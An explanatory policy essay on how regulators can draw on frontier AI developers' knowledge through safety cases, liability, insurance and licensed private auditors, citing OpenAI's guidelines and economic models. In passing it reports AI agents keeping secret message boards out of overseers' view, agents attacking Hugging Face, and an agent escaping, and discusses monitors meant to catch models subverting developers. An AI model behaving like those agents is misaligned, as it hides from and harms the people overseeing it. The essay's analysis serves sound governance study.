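A regulator can use a developer's knowledge without first learning all of it. It can require the developer to make a convincing case that its system is safe, which leaves the developer to find and explain the relevant facts. It can also make the developer pay for the harm it causes, which gives the developer a reason to act on what it knows, even if it never tells anyone.

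### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. Everyone initially assumes that the system is unsafe, so a missing argument counts against the developer. Safety cases became common after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics objected that detailed design rules did not encourage companies to look for dangers the rules did not cover.

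Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might argue that a new model is safe to open to anyone with a free account. The main claim is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer can't prove this from experience, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. It argues instead that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause one.

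| Step in the argument | Evidence | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified every ability that could lead to such an event | A report on the risks and a consultation with experts | Which experts disagreed, and why? |
| The model is below the danger level for each ability | Test results, and reports by outsiders who tried to misuse the model | Did the tests bring out everything the model can do? |
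| It will stay below that level for a year, even as users find better prompts and tools | A forecast from past trends | How accurate were earlier forecasts? |

All three steps must hold. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer can be only 86% sure of the whole argument. A model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so the remaining 14% is not the chance of a disaster. But 14% is far too much doubt to support a figure of 1 in 10 million.

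Developers can no longer argue that models lack the ability to hack, because models such as Mythos Preview clearly have it. For more capable models, Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue that their safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues added that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably.

### Why the developer should make the argument

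A regulator that writes detailed rules has to know which precautions work. Buhl and colleagues think officials would often get this wrong for frontier AI, and the rules would soon be out of date. Some of what developers know is also hard to convey, even under a duty to report it. When a regulator requires a safety case, developers choose the precautions but must explain why they are enough. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could review each case thoroughly.

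The approach has drawbacks. Reviewing a safety case takes more judgement than checking compliance with a rule, so regulators may sometimes accept weak ones. Safety cases can also be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. A regulator that never has to specify good practice may also not develop the expertise to recognise it.

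### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes the behavior of AI systems harder to predict than that of aircraft or nuclear plants.

Under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind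 of training, not the use of models by staff or customers.

OpenAI has since extended its reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. But every manager who can veto training works for a company that loses ground to competitors whenever it stops training. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports until he left, has warned that the company rushes from one launch to the next without enough care, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

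OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed a standard for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It would require companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They argue that a common standard would stop careful companies from falling behind, but they did not settle who would enforce it.

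The levels at which developers must prove safety would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. If developers took their own measurements, a developer could avoid having to prove safety by reporting that its model was below the threshold.

### When a true case misleads

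A safety case comes from the developer seeking permission, who usually knows more than the reviewer. Suppose six teams attack a safeguard, and each has a 50% chance of breaking it. There is a 66% chance that at least three teams fail, in which case the developer can present three accurate reports of failed attacks and leave out any others. A reviewer who thinks there were only three attempts will be impressed, since such a weak safeguard would survive all three only one time in eight.

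Developers may select favorable evidence without meaning to. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A long list of risks can also give false comfort if it omits the one that matters. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

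The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed the Nimrod's safety case, and in 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found it riddled with errors. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer, the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

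Supporters of safety cases can reply that a regulator has ways to limit selective reporting. It can require a list of every test, including abandoned ones, as the European Commission can by requesting documents. It can also require the developer to write down the strongest argument against its own safety case. OpenAI's guidelines include recorded dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

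Independent challenge goes further because someone with no stake in the case's success examines it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that even an unsophisticated decision-maker can reach the right decision if parties with opposing interests compete to inform it. But this works only if the challenger has a reason to look for what the developer left out and is able to find it. QinetiQ was formally independent but did not look for omissions.

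OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is a partial version of this. OpenAI says its outside assessments complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo found any of these false, OpenAI would have to rely on the others. OpenAI chose Apollo, though, and a regulator would do better to appoint the challenger itself.

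Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Catastrophes are too rare for a simple comparison between industries that use safety cases and those that don't.

### Making the developer pay

Under liability, a developer does not have to convince anybody in advance. In the earlier example, a safeguard would prevent €20 million of expected harm a year but cost either €5 million or €50 million. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will install the safeguard only if it costs €5 million. That is the decision the regulator would want, and the regulator never has to learn the cost.

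Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when liability works better than regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks and the precautions, but regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might escape being sued for it. Shavell also counted administrative costs, which favour liability because courts act only after somebody is hurt. That advantage is small for frontier AI because there are so few developers to supervise.

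Let *H* be the harm from an accident, *W* the most the developer can pay, *s* the chance that a court makes it pay, and *Δ* the amount by which a precaution reduces the chance of an accident. The precaution is worth up to *ΔH* to society, but a developer that cares only about money will spend at most

*s* × *Δ* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*).

If an accident would cause €1 trillion of harm and a precaution reduces its probability by 0.1 percentage points, society should be willing to spend up to €1 billion on the precaution. A developer that has €100 billion and an even chance of having to pay for the harm will spend no more than €50 million on it.

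Shavell's condition about knowledge mostly favours liability for AI, since developers know more than officials about their models and their costs. But liability can only draw on what a developer knows or has a reason to find out. It could not have made OpenAI act on its agents' secret message boards before the company discovered them, though it might have encouraged closer monitoring. Officials may also know more than developers about some things. AISI, for example, has compared the safeguards of several developers.

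How much a court has to learn depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was careless, so the court must work out what a careful developer would have done. This leaves the court with the same problem as a regulator, because the developer knows more about the hazards and safety costs. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could help by recording what the developer knew and why it went ahead. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the court needs to establish only the harm and its cause.

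The strongest argument against relying on liability for catastrophes is that the developer may be unable to pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay what it might owe. Even a large company can be judgment-proof. The California utility PG&E sought bankruptcy protection in January 2019, when it faced an estimated $30 billion in claims over wildfires. A developer that would go bankrupt after a €100 billion disaster has no extra financial reason to prevent a €1 trillion one. It may also expect the government to rescue it.

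A developer can avoid being sued if nobody connects the harm to its model. The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack only when OpenAI disclosed it. If an agent stole data less noticeably, the victim might not be able to identify anyone to sue. Even when the source is known, the developer can blame the customer who gave the agent its task, and the developer usually holds the records that would settle the dispute.

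The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, addresses part of this. It covers software, imposes liability without fault and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, so withholding evidence counts against the company, as in the unravelling argument. However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, so Hugging Face could not have used it.

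A court can sometimes act before the harm occurs. In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Uthmeier relied on OpenAI's admissions that it does not fully understand its product and that the technology could threaten human survival. Such an order would in effect make OpenAI prove that ChatGPT is safe. Mowshowitz does not know whether the case has merit, and some other commentators doubt that it does on free-speech grounds.

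Shavell concluded that combining liability and regulation is usually best. For AI, liability suits harms that are common, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It protects much less against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, so a regulator has more reason to demand proof of safety beforehand in such cases.

### What an insurer could find out

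Insurance can cover some of the losses a developer could not pay itself, and it can also produce information about the developer's risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use to limit losses. They can set each company's premium by its risk, monitor its conduct, refuse to cover companies that do not follow certain practices, and investigate claims. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than an auditor paid by the company it audits.

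Developers can also reveal their risk by the insurance policy they choose. Suppose an insurer takes €2.5 million off the premium if the developer agrees to bear the first €100 million of any loss. A developer that puts its chance of such a loss at 1% expects this to cost €1 million, so it accepts. One that puts the chance at 4% expects to lose €4 million, so it declines. The insurer learns something about their private estimates from these choices, as would a regulator that could see the policies.

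But a company that is insured has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. For Trout, insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He thinks they could for frontier AI, particularly for catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers, because customers have little reason to punish a company for those risks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this conclusion, but he also thinks insurers are unlikely to achieve this unless governments intervene.

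### Why premiums may be a poor guide to risk

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has few. If five developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, the record would still be consistent with an annual risk of up to about 6% for each developer. The fair premium to cover a €10 billion loss could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about €580 million a year for each. The models would also have changed so much by then that the early data would be of little use.

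Catastrophic losses are also hard to insure. An insurer can cover many house fires because they rarely happen together, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

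Competition can push premiums too low for the risk they cover. Suppose three insurers estimate the annual chance of a €500 million loss at 2%, 4% and 6%, and 4% is correct. Their break-even premiums are €10 million, €20 million and €30 million. The developer buys the cheapest policy, and a regulator who relied on its price would underestimate the risk by half. The insurer might not notice its mistake for decades, since the loss happens only once in 25 years on average. Trout adds that some insurers knowingly charge too little to gain market share.

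Insurers can even reduce the information available. Critics cited by Trout found that some insurers had encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods describe how lawyers, often chosen from insurer-approved lists, discourage investigators from writing full reports on cyberattacks because a court might demand them. For the same reason, an AI insurer could prefer that nobody record why an agent escaped.

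### What insurers were selling in 2026

By the start of 2026, general insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January. W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion of claims arising from almost any use of AI, to apply to several kinds of professional and management cover. A regulator can infer from an exclusion that insurers find a risk hard to price, but not how large the risk is.

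Specialist firms were selling insurance against narrower risks. The start-up Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offered policies that pay if an AI product performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Trout's employer sells insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard and an audit. The information these insurers collect is mainly about the products of companies that use AI, not the hazards of training a frontier model.

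Frontier developers could get only limited insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of $1 billion, the amount of damage at which California's SB 53 counts an event as a catastrophe.

Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance for a few major developers, covering only catastrophic risks. He would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would forbid them to use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the premium only moves money within the company.

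Nuclear power offers a precedent for sharing losses across an industry. American law requires $500 million of private insurance for each large nuclear plant. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. A similar pool for AI would give developers, who are best able to judge one another, a reason to do so. But five developers could spread a loss much less widely than the owners of more than 90 reactors, and they would be reluctant to open their records to one another.

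### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed another role for private companies in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set targets for outcomes and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better ways to supervise, and might be able to impose fines or order audits. The government would have to judge whether the regulators met its targets, which should be easier than supervising every model itself. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

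How hard regulators look for unsafe conduct depends on what the government pays them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two schemes. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have caught.

The model starts with a race between AI companies. A company that neglects safety moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If neglecting safety makes a company 50% faster, the companies would do better as a group by being careful once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. But competition keeps them careless until the risk reaches about 78%, not counting the cost of the safety work itself. These figures include only the companies' own losses, so the public would want them to be careful at much lower risks.

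Regulators choose whether to invest in good methods, and companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. Suppose good methods cost a regulator €1 million per company and catch 60% of unsafe companies, while poor methods catch none. The government pays €3 million under either scheme and finds out about everything the regulators miss. The table shows a regulator's profit per company, in millions of euros.

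| How companies behave | Bounty, good methods | Bounty, poor methods | Vigilant, good methods | Vigilant, poor methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the regulator's methods are good | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always careless | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Under the bounty, a regulator profits from good methods only if companies stay careless whatever it does. If its methods are good enough to deter them, it finds nothing and loses money, so it stops investing and the companies become careless again. The vigilant scheme instead pays regulators for deterrence. Bova and colleagues simulated both schemes with 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied whichever strategies did best. In the simulations, bounties destabilised the market, while vigilant incentives could sustain good regulators.

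The vigilant scheme still requires the government to discover what the regulators missed. In the top row, if it discovered only a quarter of the misses, a regulator with poor methods would earn €2.25 million on average, more than the €2 million from good ones. The government has to discover more than a third for good methods to pay better. Poor methods also pay better when companies are always careful, so the quality of regulators may fall until companies notice. Bova and colleagues therefore say that the government needs strong monitoring capacity of its own. They also advise against very generous payments in most cases, because these can lead regulators to slow down companies whose risks are low.

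The model assumes companies can see how good a regulator is and respond by being more careful. In the market Clark and Hadfield proposed, companies choose their regulator, so they may prefer a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors.

California has adopted a much weaker version. The earlier draft of SB 813 offered certified developers what Pillsbury called a "certification shield" against some lawsuits. This would have reduced *s*, the liability formula's term for the chance of having to pay, so a developer that discovered a flaw after certification would have had less reason to fix it.

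Governor Newsom signed a different version on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405 on the registration of auditors. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the state will designate "independent verification organizations", and an audit under the law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit. Developers therefore still have most of their reason to act on what they learn after an audit.

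The verifiers' incentives are still undecided. California has until 1 May 2027 to publish its rules for suspending and removing verifiers. It will have something close to a vigilant incentive if a verifier can lose its designation for missing a danger it should have found, and if the state has its own way to discover what the verifier missed.
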